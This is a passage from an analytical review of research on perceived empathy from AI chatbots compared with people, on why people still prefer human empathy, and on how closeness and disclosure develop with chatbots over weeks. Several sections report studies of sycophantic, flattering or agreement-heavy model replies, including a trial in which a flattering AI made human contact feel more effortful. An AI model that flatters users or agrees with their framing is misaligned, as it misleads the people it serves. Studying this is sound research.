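The AI's lead seems to be larger in health care. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) pooled 13 of the 15 studies in their review and found a lead of 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or about two points on a ten-point scale. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found a lead of 1.02 standard deviations (interval 0.44 to 1.60), but it pooled only four studies. Howcroft and colleagues rated six of their 15 studies as having a serious risk of bias and the other nine a moderate one. In two of the 15, both on skin conditions, the human professionals scored higher.

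These averages suggest that AI replies should usually keep some of their lead even when people know an AI wrote them. Results from experiments that used truthful labels are broadly consistent with this.

| Experiment | Authors of the human replies | Raters | Result with truthful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues | Physicians answering strangers on Reddit | Onlookers imagining they were the patient | AI ahead by 0.72 points |
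| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, second experiment | Volunteers selected for compassion | Onlookers | AI ahead by 0.27 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, third experiment | Trained crisis responders | Onlookers | AI ahead by 0.38 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Online participants | Onlookers | AI ahead by 0.40 on understanding, behind by 0.23 on shared emotion |
| Yin and colleagues | Untrained participants | Recipients | About equal on feeling heard |

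A study of therapy transcripts is an exception. Once evaluators knew the sources, they scored the human versions much higher than the AI ones. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* quotes one of the researchers, Jain, as saying that people's judgements are "also shaped by what they think the source is". In therapy, people may care especially about who is listening, but one study can't establish that.

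### How fair the comparison is

The size of the AI's lead depends on whom it is compared with. The AskDocs physicians were answering strangers for free, and Ruben and colleagues warn that they probably write differently to their own patients. The crisis responders had trained to support people by telephone, where tone of voice and silence matter a great deal, and only five of them wrote replies. Raters found them no more compassionate than the selected volunteers. Their written replies may therefore be a poor measure of how well they comfort someone on a call.

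Time probably matters as well. The coders' strongest impression of the physicians was that they were in a hurry, and a hurried reply can seem uncaring whatever its author feels. Howcroft and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT's full answers seemed more empathic than those of plastic surgery staff, but its brief answers did not reliably seem so. The comparison is still fair for a patient choosing between a chatbot and a busy physician, because the chatbot has unlimited time. But it doesn't show that an AI would seem more empathic than a friend who spent an hour writing a letter.

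Raters may recognise AI replies even without labels. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of advice about medicines, evaluators at three levels of expertise recognised at least 69 of the chatbot's 70 answers. Readers who recognise a chatbot's style may mark the reply down for coming from AI, in which case blind studies would underestimate how much people like the wording itself. Festor and colleagues reduced this problem by using only the texts from each source that earlier readers had found most human. GPT-4's advice still scored higher on most measures.

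Onlookers and recipients may want different things from a reply. An onlooker can check whether it mentions the feeling and sounds kind, while the person who wrote in knows whether it fits their problem. Only one experiment in the table asked recipients, and it is also the only one in which the AI had no lead. It differed from the others in many ways, so this is only a reason to test recipients more often. The type of onlooker also mattered in a study of answers about lupus, which is included in Howcroft and colleagues' review. In English, patients saw a clear advantage for ChatGPT and specialists did not, while in Chinese the result was reversed.

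Most of this research also tests single messages, which favours replies that look complete. Ruben and colleagues left out answers that asked the patient for more information, because those implied that the conversation would continue. Yet a good listener often starts by asking a question. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first sample, between 1% and 11% of replies, depending on the model, included a question about the person's feelings or situation. A chatbot can ask questions later in a real conversation, and Rubin and colleagues found that the label effect persisted over repeated exchanges. However, nobody in these studies read enough replies about their own life to notice the template. The designer may feel relieved the first time a chatbot says that the fear of exposure is understandable, but by the tenth confession the same opening may sound less like understanding.

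## Why people discount machine empathy and still choose people

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht let participants choose between empathy from a person and empathy from an AI. Participants chose a person more often, even though they rated the AI's replies as more empathic. The three psychologists call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". Most earlier experiments had assigned each participant a reply, sometimes with a false label. In this study, participants picked the source themselves, and that source actually wrote the reply they read.

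### Two decks of cards

In the first study, 152 adults imagined themselves in 20 painful scenes. In one, they went to tell their father how much they cared about him and found that he had died in his sleep. They wrote three words for how they felt, then chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI". Student research assistants had written the human replies, and GPT-4o had written the AI replies. Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales and the effort that had gone into them on a five-point scale.

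The second study repeated this with university students. The third used better human replies, which Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected from selected volunteers and trained crisis responders. In the fourth, people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a person or the AI would respond to each. Later they received replies to one situation they had assigned to a person and one they had assigned to the AI.

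| Study | Participants | Authors of the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in empathy | AI's lead in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (includes comfort and connection) | 0.61 |
| 2 | 196 students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected volunteers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 148 adults | Other online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

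The preference for people was consistent but slight. In the second study, 69% of students chose a human in most of their 20 trials. About 68% would have done so if every student had a 58% chance of picking a human each time. The students' choices fit that pattern closely, so nearly all of them seem to have used both decks and chosen people slightly more often. They lost nothing by choosing either deck, and some may have switched out of curiosity.

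The AI's lead in ratings depended heavily on how good the human replies were. It fell from 0.83 points to 0.18 in the third study, where the human replies came from people selected or trained for the task, and people also chose humans most often in that study. That study also used different scenes, half of them happy, so the better replies may not explain the whole change. Even so, most of the paradox in the second study came from comparing GPT-4o with students who weren't especially good at consoling people. The AI also had no reliable lead over good human replies in how authentic the replies felt or how connected people felt to the responder, and those ratings are closer to intimacy than empathy ratings are.

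### When people choose the AI

People sometimes choose AI over humans. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI or another participant. Across three studies, 63% to 76% chose the AI.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the format explains the difference. Wenger's participants would receive a single written reply, whereas most of Shi's expected a live conversation, in which a stranger might judge them. People who chose the AI thought it would be much less judgemental than a person and almost as supportive. Those who chose a person saw no difference in judgement and thought the person would be far more supportive. Fear of judgement therefore seems to affect whom people choose to talk to as well as how much they disclose.

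In two of the studies, participants then talked by text for five minutes with a partner who was not always the kind they had chosen. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. People who had chosen an AI and got one rated it more empathic than people with a human partner rated theirs. People who had chosen a human and got an AI did not rate it detectably more empathic than a human partner, though they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model that graded the transcripts rated the AI equally empathic in both cases, so the difference probably came from how people interpreted its words.

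This weakens one half of Wenger's paradox, because his participants rated an AI reply only when they had just asked for one. Shi and colleagues found that AI does best in that situation. If participants who wanted a human reply had received an AI reply instead, AI's lead might have been even smaller.

### Four reasons to want a person

Researchers have offered several overlapping explanations for why people discount empathy from a machine or prefer to get it from a person. Each explanation has at least one implication that the others don't.

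| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Empathy is valuable because it costs the giver time or effort | Visible human effort makes a reply more comforting, and effortless replies count for less |
| Empathy predicts how the giver will behave later | The source matters most when the two will deal with each other again |
| Empathy requires someone who can share the feeling | An AI label lowers ratings of shared feeling more than ratings of understanding |
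| People dislike AI | An AI label lowers every rating, especially among people who think badly of AI |

Effort may still be a good explanation, even though Wenger's participants thought in all four studies that more effort had gone into the AI's replies. GPT-4o gave up nothing to write them, and Wenger and colleagues suggest that the question about effort may have struck people as a category error, so they answered as if the AI were human. A careful paragraph looks like hard work whoever wrote it. If people were judging the paragraph, their answers tell us little about how much effort they thought the AI had made.

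Perceived effort was also more strongly associated with empathy when the reply came from a person. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.00 extra points of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. The difference was smaller in the third study (0.78 versus 0.62), and the fourth found a similar pattern but had too few ratings to confirm it. These are correlations, and people may see effort in a reply because it moved them. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports that perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support in experiments that varied how much effort went into telling a story and responding to it.

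The effort account also gets support from the order of events in Wenger's experiments. Participants picked a deck before reading the reply, so they chose based on what they hoped to get from a person and then rated what they got. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who chose a human and got one received less emotional support than they had expected. Such a gap could produce the paradox without any inconsistency. But Wenger's participants chose up to 20 times, so those who were disappointed should have learned to switch.

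People may want attention more than labour. Some of Rubin's participants were willing to wait for a person to read their story even though they would get no reply. The AI-assisted peer supporters in *PeerPen* (2026) rated their own replies highly for empathy, but some worried about whether the responder had really engaged with the person asking for help. A reply in peer support also shows that somebody read the message and chose to spend time on it, and good wording can't replace that attention.

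Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives a different account in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026). She proposes that empathy changes what people expect from a relationship, including how close it will become and how committed the other person will be. Empathy that is low-effort, automated or outsourced is a less reliable basis for these expectations. Effort matters in her account because it makes the signal believable, but a message that takes little effort can still be informative. A friend's text saying "Oh no, I'll ring tonight" takes five seconds to write, and the recipient may still learn more from it about what to expect from the sender than from a stranger's long letter.

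The account explains well why people object when a friend uses AI to write a kind message. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. The paper argues that finding words for a feeling helps prove the feeling is real, so when AI has polished a message, the recipient can't tell whether the sender cares or only knows that they ought to.

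The account explains Wenger's experiments less well, because the human responders were strangers whom participants would never meet. Participants could learn nothing from the replies about a future relationship, yet they still slightly preferred the human ones. Perry could answer that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, or that the preference was slight because much of the usual value was missing. Another result from Shi and colleagues fits the second answer. When they asked a separate group about discussing personal issues and didn't specify that the human was a stranger, 82% said they would choose a human and 25% an AI (people could choose both). But friends and partners also know more about us than strangers do, so this result doesn't show that prediction is the reason. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same reply and telling only some of them that they would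 work with its author the following week.

The label studies give the best support for the idea that people want someone who can share their feelings. In Rubin's experiments, the AI label mainly hurt replies that expressed shared feeling or care, rather than understanding. Wenger's exploratory results also fit this idea, since the AI's lead was larger for replies written to express concern than for replies written to share the person's experience. But the idea is an incomplete explanation, because people can care about someone without having been through the same thing. For example, a colleague who has never been nervous before a presentation could still comfort the designer.

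A general dislike of AI can explain at most part of the discount. It would explain why Reis and colleagues found that an AI label made medical advice seem less reliable as well as less empathic. Wenger and colleagues accept that their result may reflect a wider aversion to algorithms, since people also avoid AI advice about dating and moral dilemmas. But dislike doesn't explain why people don't discount an AI's understanding, or why most people in the live-conversation studies chose the AI. Festor and colleagues found that attitudes to AI had only a modest influence on ratings of relationship advice. In a survey for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 228 people valued emotional support more from those close to them than from an AI, but showed no detectable preference for practical advice. People who simply disliked AI would presumably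 have rated its advice lower too.

### Whether it matters that the feeling is missing

Some critics think people are right to discount machine empathy. According to Nautilus, Perry told a conference that when a chatbot says it feels someone's pain, "it's just faking it", though she accepts that it can express an understanding of another person's perspective. Weizenbaum called ELIZA a parody of empathy because he thought real empathy requires taking part in the other person's experience of their problem. In *Replika in the Metaverse*, Andrew McStay argues that what computed empathy lacks is a moral dimension, not accuracy or shared experience. On one reading, a machine could describe the designer's dread exactly and still not be answerable for how it treated the designer.

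Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024, *In praise of empathic AI*) ask how a machine's expressions of empathy affect the person who receives them, leaving aside whether a machine can have empathy. They argue that human welfare could improve if more people felt heard and cared for. They compare the experience to being absorbed in a television drama, which can move viewers who know that the characters are invented.

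Inzlicht and colleagues also think that critics compare AI with an idealised human. People get tired of empathising, avoid doing it for strangers, and empathise more readily with members of their own group. They may also treat others unfairly for the sake of someone they feel for. ChatGPT showed none of these failings when Inzlicht and colleagues tried similar situations on it, but these were informal tests of an early version, so they are weak evidence that language models are impartial. The claim that chatbots don't tire is safer, since one will listen at two in the morning, when the designer's friends are asleep.

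Part of the dispute is about how to define empathy. *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* notes that traditional models define empathy by what the empathiser feels, which rules AI out, and proposes a different definition. But a new definition won't settle whether anyone has been deceived, because "I feel your pain" is still false when a chatbot says it. Inzlicht and colleagues agree that it is dishonest to offer machine empathy without disclosing its source. They noticed that ChatGPT used words of shared feeling while also stating that it couldn't share feelings as humans do, and they wondered how much such disclaimers matter.

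The recipient's point of view doesn't clearly favour AI either. In Wenger's experiments, recipients rated the AI's replies higher but still asked for a person more often. Anyone who puts recipients first has to consider their choices as well as their ratings. Some recipients may want to *be* cared for, not just feel cared for. Inzlicht and colleagues recognised this possibility and called it an open question whether people need to feel that someone willingly made the effort for them.

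Imitated empathy irritates some users even when a conversation helps them. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, had 100 employees of a US technology company discuss a stressful work situation with a GPT-4o chatbot. Their stress fell slightly on average, though the study had no control group. One employee wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", and another felt the chatbot was "trying too hard". A third didn't trust software that can't feel emotions. Others responded well to the same manner. One called a message "kind" while knowing it was automated, and another knew the chatbot was a machine but still felt it was making an effort to understand.

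The researchers hadn't asked about empathy, so these comments can't show how common each reaction is. But many employees valued the chatbot's structured questions, which helped them rethink their situation without the chatbot claiming to feel anything.

### Whether the discount will fade

If people value empathy from AI less because AI is unfamiliar, the discount should shrink as they use it. But if they value it less because AI feels nothing and gives up nothing to offer it, more experience shouldn't reduce the discount much, and might even make those facts more obvious.

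Experience makes people more willing to turn to AI. After five-minute conversations, 70.1% of Shi's participants who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift also occurred among people who had originally wanted a human. Their opinion of the AI's emotional support rose to about the level initially held by people who had preferred AI from the start.

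A longer study with OpenAI found a similar shift. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among people assigned to personal topics, the share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while it hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal ones (20.2% to 19.0%). Those two groups were 11 points apart at the start, a gap that chance would not easily produce in groups of roughly 330. Also, well under half of those who enrolled were in the final sample. People who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have dropped out, which would leave a sample more open to it.

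Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that this kind of exposure often happens by accident. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who prompted it, and gets a sympathetic answer. People who would never have picked the AI deck may learn what AI empathy is like this way.

None of this shows that the discount is fading. Someone can find an AI a convenient listener and still value its words less than the same words from a friend. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* illustrates how one attitude can change without another. After five days of friendly chat with an AI, 52 people rated the technology's understanding of their feelings and needs 0.74 standard deviations higher than they did after a period of journaling, but their trust in AI chatbots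 was no different.

Experience also doesn't seem to remove the objection. In Bhattacharjee's study, 95 of the 100 employees had used chatbots for at least six months, and some still found the empathy false. Heavy users will also see more of the formula that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in most AI replies. To measure the discount directly, researchers would need to give people identical replies under human and AI labels, let them use a chatbot for several months, and then repeat the test. The explanations suggest that any general distrust should ease with use, but that people should keep discounting replies like "it hurts me to hear that" for as long as they believe chatbots can't feel hurt.

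The gap could also close if people come to value human empathy less. Inzlicht and colleagues warned that people who get used to AI's tireless sympathy might be disappointed by human sympathy, which is conditional and restrained. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tested a similar idea in a three-week trial. Its 1,364 participants either discussed personal topics with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI to talk to. The flattering AI consistently seemed more understanding across sessions, and its users came to feel that dealing with other people was more work.

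## How closeness develops over weeks and months

A single conversation can test only the first step of social penetration theory. The theory predicts that two people start with shallow topics, find the exchange rewarding, come to trust each other, and then move on to deeper topics, growing closer throughout. The designer and the colleague, for example, would talk about prototypes for some time before either mentioned feeling like a fraud.

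Closeness could develop differently with a chatbot than with a person. If confiding in a chatbot carries little social risk, users have less reason to wait and may open up on the first day. Closeness may also fall over repeated conversations if much of the chatbot's appeal is its novelty.

### Mitsuku and Replika

The early studies that followed people over time had conflicting results. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, communication researchers at Tilburg University, had more than a hundred people, mostly students, talk to the chatbot Mitsuku (now called Kuki) every other day for three weeks. They described the results in *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019) and published them in 2021. No friendships formed. People found Mitsuku funny and were impressed by what it knew, but their enthusiasm fell with every conversation. It repeated itself, barely recalled earlier chats and sometimes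 gave baffling or inappropriate answers. Conversations usually become more personal as people get to know each other, but these didn't.

Marita Skjuve and colleagues found nearly the opposite with Replika. Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human – Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), brings together three studies. In the first, 18 people with an established relationship with Replika looked back on how it had formed. In the second, the researchers interviewed 25 people who had recently started using the app over 12 weeks. For the third, *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human–Chatbot Relationships*, they sent questionnaires every two weeks to 28 new users, some of whom were also in the second.

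Most of these relationships developed roughly as social penetration theory predicts, with more disclosure accompanying a closer bond. But the new users started to disclose at different points, and their disclosure followed four patterns over the 12 weeks. Technical faults and unpredictable behaviour held some relationships back and ended others. The thesis argues that the theory needs adapting for chatbots, by accepting that disclosure isn't mutual and by treating trust as partly practical and partly emotional.

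The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the studies differed in at least three ways. First, they used different chatbots. Mitsuku could hardly follow a conversation from one day to the next, while Replika's users valued feeling accepted by it and having a variety of things to do with it.

The studies also differ in self-selection. Croes and Antheunis assigned people to a chatbot and asked them to keep talking to it whether or not they enjoyed it. Everyone in Skjuve's studies had chosen to use a companion app, and the first study included only people whose relationship had lasted, which excluded anyone who found Replika dull in the first week. The second and third studies reduce this problem by starting earlier, but they don't remove it.

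The last difference is novelty. When it fades, people using an app by choice can stop, but people who have to keep going will report their disappointment.

The age of the technology can't fully explain Mitsuku's failure. Students in Yi-Chieh Lee's study also talked to an older chatbot for three weeks, and those who heard its deep disclosures felt steadily closer to it. That chatbot relied heavily on prepared lines and led the conversation, so it was probably less likely to say something absurd. Mitsuku may have failed more because it was incoherent and repetitive than because of any general limit on how close people can feel to machines.

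The studies also used different methods. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024), a student thesis, describes the disagreement as one between laboratory studies that average over groups and studies that follow individuals in everyday use. If some people grow attached while others lose interest, average closeness can stay flat or fall even though a few relationships are developing as the theory predicts.

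### Five days, ten days and four weeks

Newer studies use chatbots that run on language models, which removes most of the incoherence. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, also avoided much of the self-selection by recruiting people through a website for paid research instead of a companion app. They analysed data from the 992 people who completed five daily conversations, each 15 to 20 minutes long, about their relationships with other people. Closeness on the seven-picture circles scale rose by about 0.15 points a day, or 0.6 points between the first conversation and the fifth. People also agreed a little more each day that the conversation had been "intimate or deep".

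So people who did not seek out a chatbot companion can still grow close to one. But five days may be too short for boredom to set in, and the researchers chose the topics. These began with what makes a healthy relationship, moved on the fourth day to an occasion when someone hurt the participant, and ended with a difficult conversation the participant needs to have. The schedule could have produced some of the increase in depth, and perhaps some of the closeness. It resembles a slow version of Fast Friends, but the study had no comparison group that kept to small talk.

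In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 university students hold open-topic conversations with InteLLA, a voice agent running on GPT-4o-mini, for about five minutes a day over ten days. After each conversation, the students rated five things, each with two questions. Only their comfort discussing a wide range of topics and personal matters rose reliably, by about 0.08 points a day on a seven-point scale. Familiarity, which combined a sense of knowing InteLLA with a sense that it empathised, stayed flat.

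Hwang and colleagues ran the longest of the three studies. They surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI and recruited 110 of them to chat weekly with Study Bot, a plain chatbot running on GPT-4.1. In the fourth week, 84 were still taking part. Participants had already rated their own companion on the same scales, so the researchers could see how quickly Study Bot's ratings approached the companion's.

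Most ratings fell in the second week and then recovered. Hwang and colleagues say that Study Bot's ratings converged with those of people's own companions on 16 of 22 measures, including friend-like feelings and engagement. That description is generous, because by their own estimates Study Bot trailed people's companions on friend-like feelings by 0.56 points in the first week, 1.01 in the second and 0.64 in the fourth, so the gap was no smaller in the fourth week than in the first. They also acknowledge that less engaged people were more likely to drop out, which would raise the later averages even if nobody's feelings changed.

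The depth of disclosure people reported grew more clearly, from an average of 3.81 in the first week to 4.17 in the fourth. The gap with people's own companions shrank from 0.96 points to 0.54. The paper labels this measure as having "diverged over time", although its figures show the gap narrowing.

| Study | People and conversations | Change in disclosure | Change in closeness or similar feelings |
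|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people, five daily text chats | Rated depth up by about 0.4 | Closeness up by about 0.6 |
| Sumida and colleagues | 24 students, ten daily voice chats | Comfort with disclosure up by about 0.7 | No reliable change in familiarity |
| Hwang and colleagues | 110 companion users at the start, four weekly text chats | Reported depth up by about 0.4 | Friend-like feelings down by 0.1, intensity of the relationship up by 0.1 |

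All of these are seven-point scales. Disclosure rose slowly in every study, but closeness clearly rose in only one. That study was by far the largest, and the smaller ones could have missed a modest increase. By a rough calculation from the published figures, familiarity with InteLLA could have risen by about 0.6 points over the ten days without the analysis detecting it. Familiarity and friend-like feelings also aren't quite the same as closeness.

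### A deep start

These gains are small next to the closeness people reported after their first conversation. The averages that Akbulut and colleagues published imply a rating of about 3.9 out of 7 on the first day and about 4.5 four days later. The first figure is close to strangers' ratings after Fast Friends, and the second is close to students' ratings of the closest relationship in their lives. This is weak evidence that a chatbot comes close to a best friend within a week, because people may choose a picture in the middle of the scale when they don't know how to rate a chatbot, and nobody rated closeness before the first conversation. But if the ratings do reflect closeness, most of it came at the start.

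Disclosure looks similar. Hwang and colleagues' participants rated the depth of their disclosure near the middle of the scale in the first week, and their ratings rose by only about a third of a point afterwards. But these participants already had AI companions, and their ratings of those companions strongly predicted their ratings of Study Bot, so they may have carried over habits of confiding from an older relationship. Skjuve's new Replika users give a better idea of what beginners do, and some opened up much earlier than others.

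An early confession doesn't necessarily contradict social penetration theory. Someone who expects no judgement has less need to test the listener first, so the theory's account of costs and rewards can hold even when people disclose sooner than it predicts.

Outsiders also have trouble judging how deep a disclosure is. Replika users sometimes regarded talk about their daily activities as personal or intimate, according to Skjuve's thesis. A researcher would probably rate "I stayed in again on Saturday" as shallow, but the person typing it may never have told anyone how often they spend Saturdays alone. Researchers who rate only the words could therefore miss intimate disclosures early on, or mistake a change of subject for a change in trust.

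### Which comes first

In social penetration theory, disclosure brings people closer, and closeness leads to more disclosure. Akbulut and colleagues saw both rise over the same few days, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell which came first.

Hwang and colleagues tried to find the order statistically. They tested 840 chains of variables in their survey, running from how people saw their companion, to friend-like feelings, to disclosure and engagement, and then to attachment or dependence. Nearly all the chains were significant. When the researchers put disclosure and engagement before the friend-like feelings, about half stopped being significant. This hints that warm feelings lead to disclosure more than the reverse. But everyone answered all the questions in one survey, and the test depends on how strongly the answers correlate, so it can't show which came first.

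Sumida and colleagues used ratings from ten successive days to test whether one kind of rating predicted another the next day. For each pair of ratings, they adjusted for stable differences between people and for the previous day's value of the rating they were trying to predict. An enjoyable conversation predicted more comfort with disclosure the next day, and so did the feeling that InteLLA remembered and understood the speaker. They report no reliable link between comfort with disclosure and familiarity in either direction.

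The link from enjoyment to disclosure fits the theory's account of how people weigh rewards, since students who found the last exchange rewarding were readier to disclose more. The missing link is a problem for the other half of the loop, in which disclosure should bring people closer. With only 24 students and 20 possible links, however, the presence or absence of any one link is weak evidence. The students also rated how comfortable they were with disclosing, which isn't the same as how much they told InteLLA. They were speaking English, and at least one came to treat the sessions as speaking practice, so some of the growing comfort may have been confidence in the language.

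The evidence that disclosure leads to closeness, as the theory predicts, is better within a single conversation. Telari and colleagues found that deeper questions increased closeness by leading people to disclose more. Both results could be right if disclosure makes people feel closer during a conversation, and how they remember that conversation affects how much they are willing to disclose in the next one.

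The averages also hide sudden changes. Sumida and colleagues counted a "crash" when a rating's day-to-day change was more than a standard deviation below the average change, and a "surge" when it was more than a standard deviation above. Familiarity crashed 35 times and surged 34 times in 202 day-to-day changes, which is why its average stayed about the same. Enjoyment stayed up after 21 of its 28 surges and returned to its earlier level after 11 of its 21 crashes. These swings don't fit very well with the usual picture of people moving steadily inwards through layers, although Altman and Taylor did allow for people pulling back.

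### What memory adds

Fox and Gambino argued in 2021 that relationships with robots couldn't develop far, partly because robots at the time remembered so little. Mitsuku's users also complained about the chatbot's poor memory, and they liked it when it did refer to an earlier conversation. According to social penetration theory, memory should matter a good deal, because a relationship with a partner who forgets everything keeps returning to the first layer.

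InteLLA stored its conversations and looked up relevant parts as it talked. It opened each session after the first by mentioning something the student had said before. Students who felt more remembered one day were more comfortable disclosing the next, and those who were more comfortable disclosing enjoyed the conversation more. Feeling remembered had no other detectable link to later enjoyment.

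This is ambiguous evidence for memory because of how it was measured. One of the two questions asked whether InteLLA remembered past conversations, and the other asked whether it "understands me". Feeling understood is part of perceived responsiveness, so the result may support the intimacy process model as much as memory. InteLLA also had the same memory system for everyone, and students felt more remembered after days they had enjoyed. People who are enjoying a chatbot may notice what it remembers more than what it forgets.

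Akbulut and colleagues varied what a chatbot knew about each person. In one group, it received a summary of all its earlier conversations with that person. In another, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand, and in the third it started from nothing each day. People found both informed chatbots clearly more personalised. Yet closeness was almost the same in all three groups (4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the profile and 4.16 with neither) and rose at about the same rate. The comparison is precise enough that memory is unlikely to have added more than about 0.3 points.

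Memory may have affected how much people said. The number of personal details in their messages rose each day in every group, and about 60% faster with the chatbot that remembered. People in that group did not report deeper conversations than the others. They may have told the chatbot more without noticing, or they may just have been giving updates, such as how a talk with a sister had gone, which add details but not depth. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and didn't correct it for the number of tests they ran, so the result needs to be replicated.

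The chatbots also used their memories very differently. Akbulut and colleagues told theirs to personalise subtly, never to state that it had a summary, and to open every session with a neutral statement of the day's topic. InteLLA mentioned earlier conversations in its first sentence. One student said that just hearing their own name made the chat feel like "an extension of yesterday's conversation". If closeness depends on seeing that someone has remembered, the larger experiment may have hidden what matters. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues describe, weakly supports this idea. Giving an AI access to past chats made people see it more as a friend than a tool, but didn't make it more appealing.

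A chatbot that shows it remembers users also risks disappointing them more when its memory fails. InteLLA once forgot the name of a student's cat and asked the same questions again. The student stopped trying to build a relationship and used it for speaking practice instead. Most people would forgive a friend for that, perhaps because they have other evidence that the friend cares. Chatbot users have little besides the replies to show them that the chatbot was paying attention.

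### When the user steps back

In social penetration theory, the listener also adjusts, going deeper when the other person does and easing off when they retreat. Kwok and colleagues examined how language models, in the listener's role, respond as a user opens up and pulls back.

This is hard to determine from ordinary chat logs, because someone who has just said something intimate has usually said other intimate things already. A warm reply could be a response to the latest message or to everything before it. Kwok and colleagues therefore kept the latest message the same and varied the earlier ones. They used the four levels of depth that the designer's remarks illustrated, from sketches for a device to the fear of exposure, and added a level zero for remarks that disclose nothing, such as a comment about getting a latte.

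The researchers had a language model play characters who each had one of six topics to discuss, such as family or career, and one of seven vulnerabilities, such as shame or a fear of abandonment. They ran each combination three times, which gave 126 conversations for each disclosure pattern with each model tested. They compared conversations that moved from shallow to deep disclosure with ones that stayed deep, and conversations that moved from deep to shallow with ones that stayed shallow. In each comparison, they added the same test message to both kinds of conversation and compared the replies on 26 measures of social behaviour. Three of the four tested models also served as the panel that scored the replies.

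Conversation history made a detectable difference in 119 of 832 comparisons, or 14%. It most often affected whether a model accepted the user's own account. In one case, the user said they were focusing on work and climbing. Qwen3-32B called this a smart way to manage their energy when the conversation had deepened gradually, but a "shield" against what they were "really" feeling when it had been deep from the start.

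Neither the maximum depth of the user's disclosures nor their order made much difference to the AI's replies on its own. The replies changed much more often (in 20% of comparisons) when the user had disclosed more deeply and for longer. Kwok and colleagues attribute this to accumulated exposure to deep disclosure, but they can't yet separate the effect of depth from the effects of how long the deep disclosure lasted or how recent it was.

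The effect also outlasted the disclosures. Kwok and colleagues compared conversations in which users opened up and then returned to shallow topics with conversations that were shallow throughout, testing each measure separately for each of the four models. At first, the two kinds of conversation differed on 38 combinations of model and measure. Four shallow messages later, they still differed on 30, and the typical difference was a little over half its original size. One simulated user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks, then moved on to schedules and coursework. When the user later mentioned needing to find the instructions for a project, the model advised them to stop and ground themselves if searching set off another attack.

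To compare models with people, Kwok and colleagues used ESConv, a collection of conversations between people seeking emotional support and people giving it. They selected stretches in which the seeker's disclosures deepened, receded, or did one and then the other, and compared the supporters' replies with those of eight models in conversations that followed the same patterns. All eight models scored higher than the supporters on empathy, validation and agreement in every pattern. The table shows how many of the models also *changed* their behaviour differently from the supporters as the conversation went on.

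| Behaviour | Disclosures deepen | Disclosures recede | Deepen, then recede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the user's framing | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Agreement or flattery | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Validation, on a test of sycophancy | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Validation, on AnthroBench | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Empathy | 5 | 4 | 8 |

On the first three rows, models differed from people most consistently when the user moved to something less personal. The pattern isn't general, since the two measures of validation point in opposite directions when disclosures only deepen or only recede, and most of the behaviours left out of the table differed about equally often in all three columns. Two conversations show how the responses can differ. A human supporter told an anxious student that the worry was valid, then asked what the score had been when the student turned to the test itself. GPT-4.1 gave brisk encouragement when a user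 remarked early on about keeping a loft conversion cheap. After the same user had confided something painful, it answered another remark about the budget with "It's tough when you're working hard".

People often return to practical matters to signal that they have said enough. If the designer confesses to feeling like a fraud and then asks about Thursday's meeting, a tactful colleague answers the question about Thursday. But the designer would be glad if the same colleague asked a week later how the presentation went. Whether it is tactful to bring up a disclosure again depends mostly on timing, and Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether users would find the models' replies attentive or unnecessary. Their simulated users also followed a fixed schedule of disclosure depths regardless of the models' replies, so they couldn't disclose less after a clumsy reply or more after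 a good one. The study covered only single conversations, so it doesn't show how models behave when someone returns after a week.

### How much of the sequence holds

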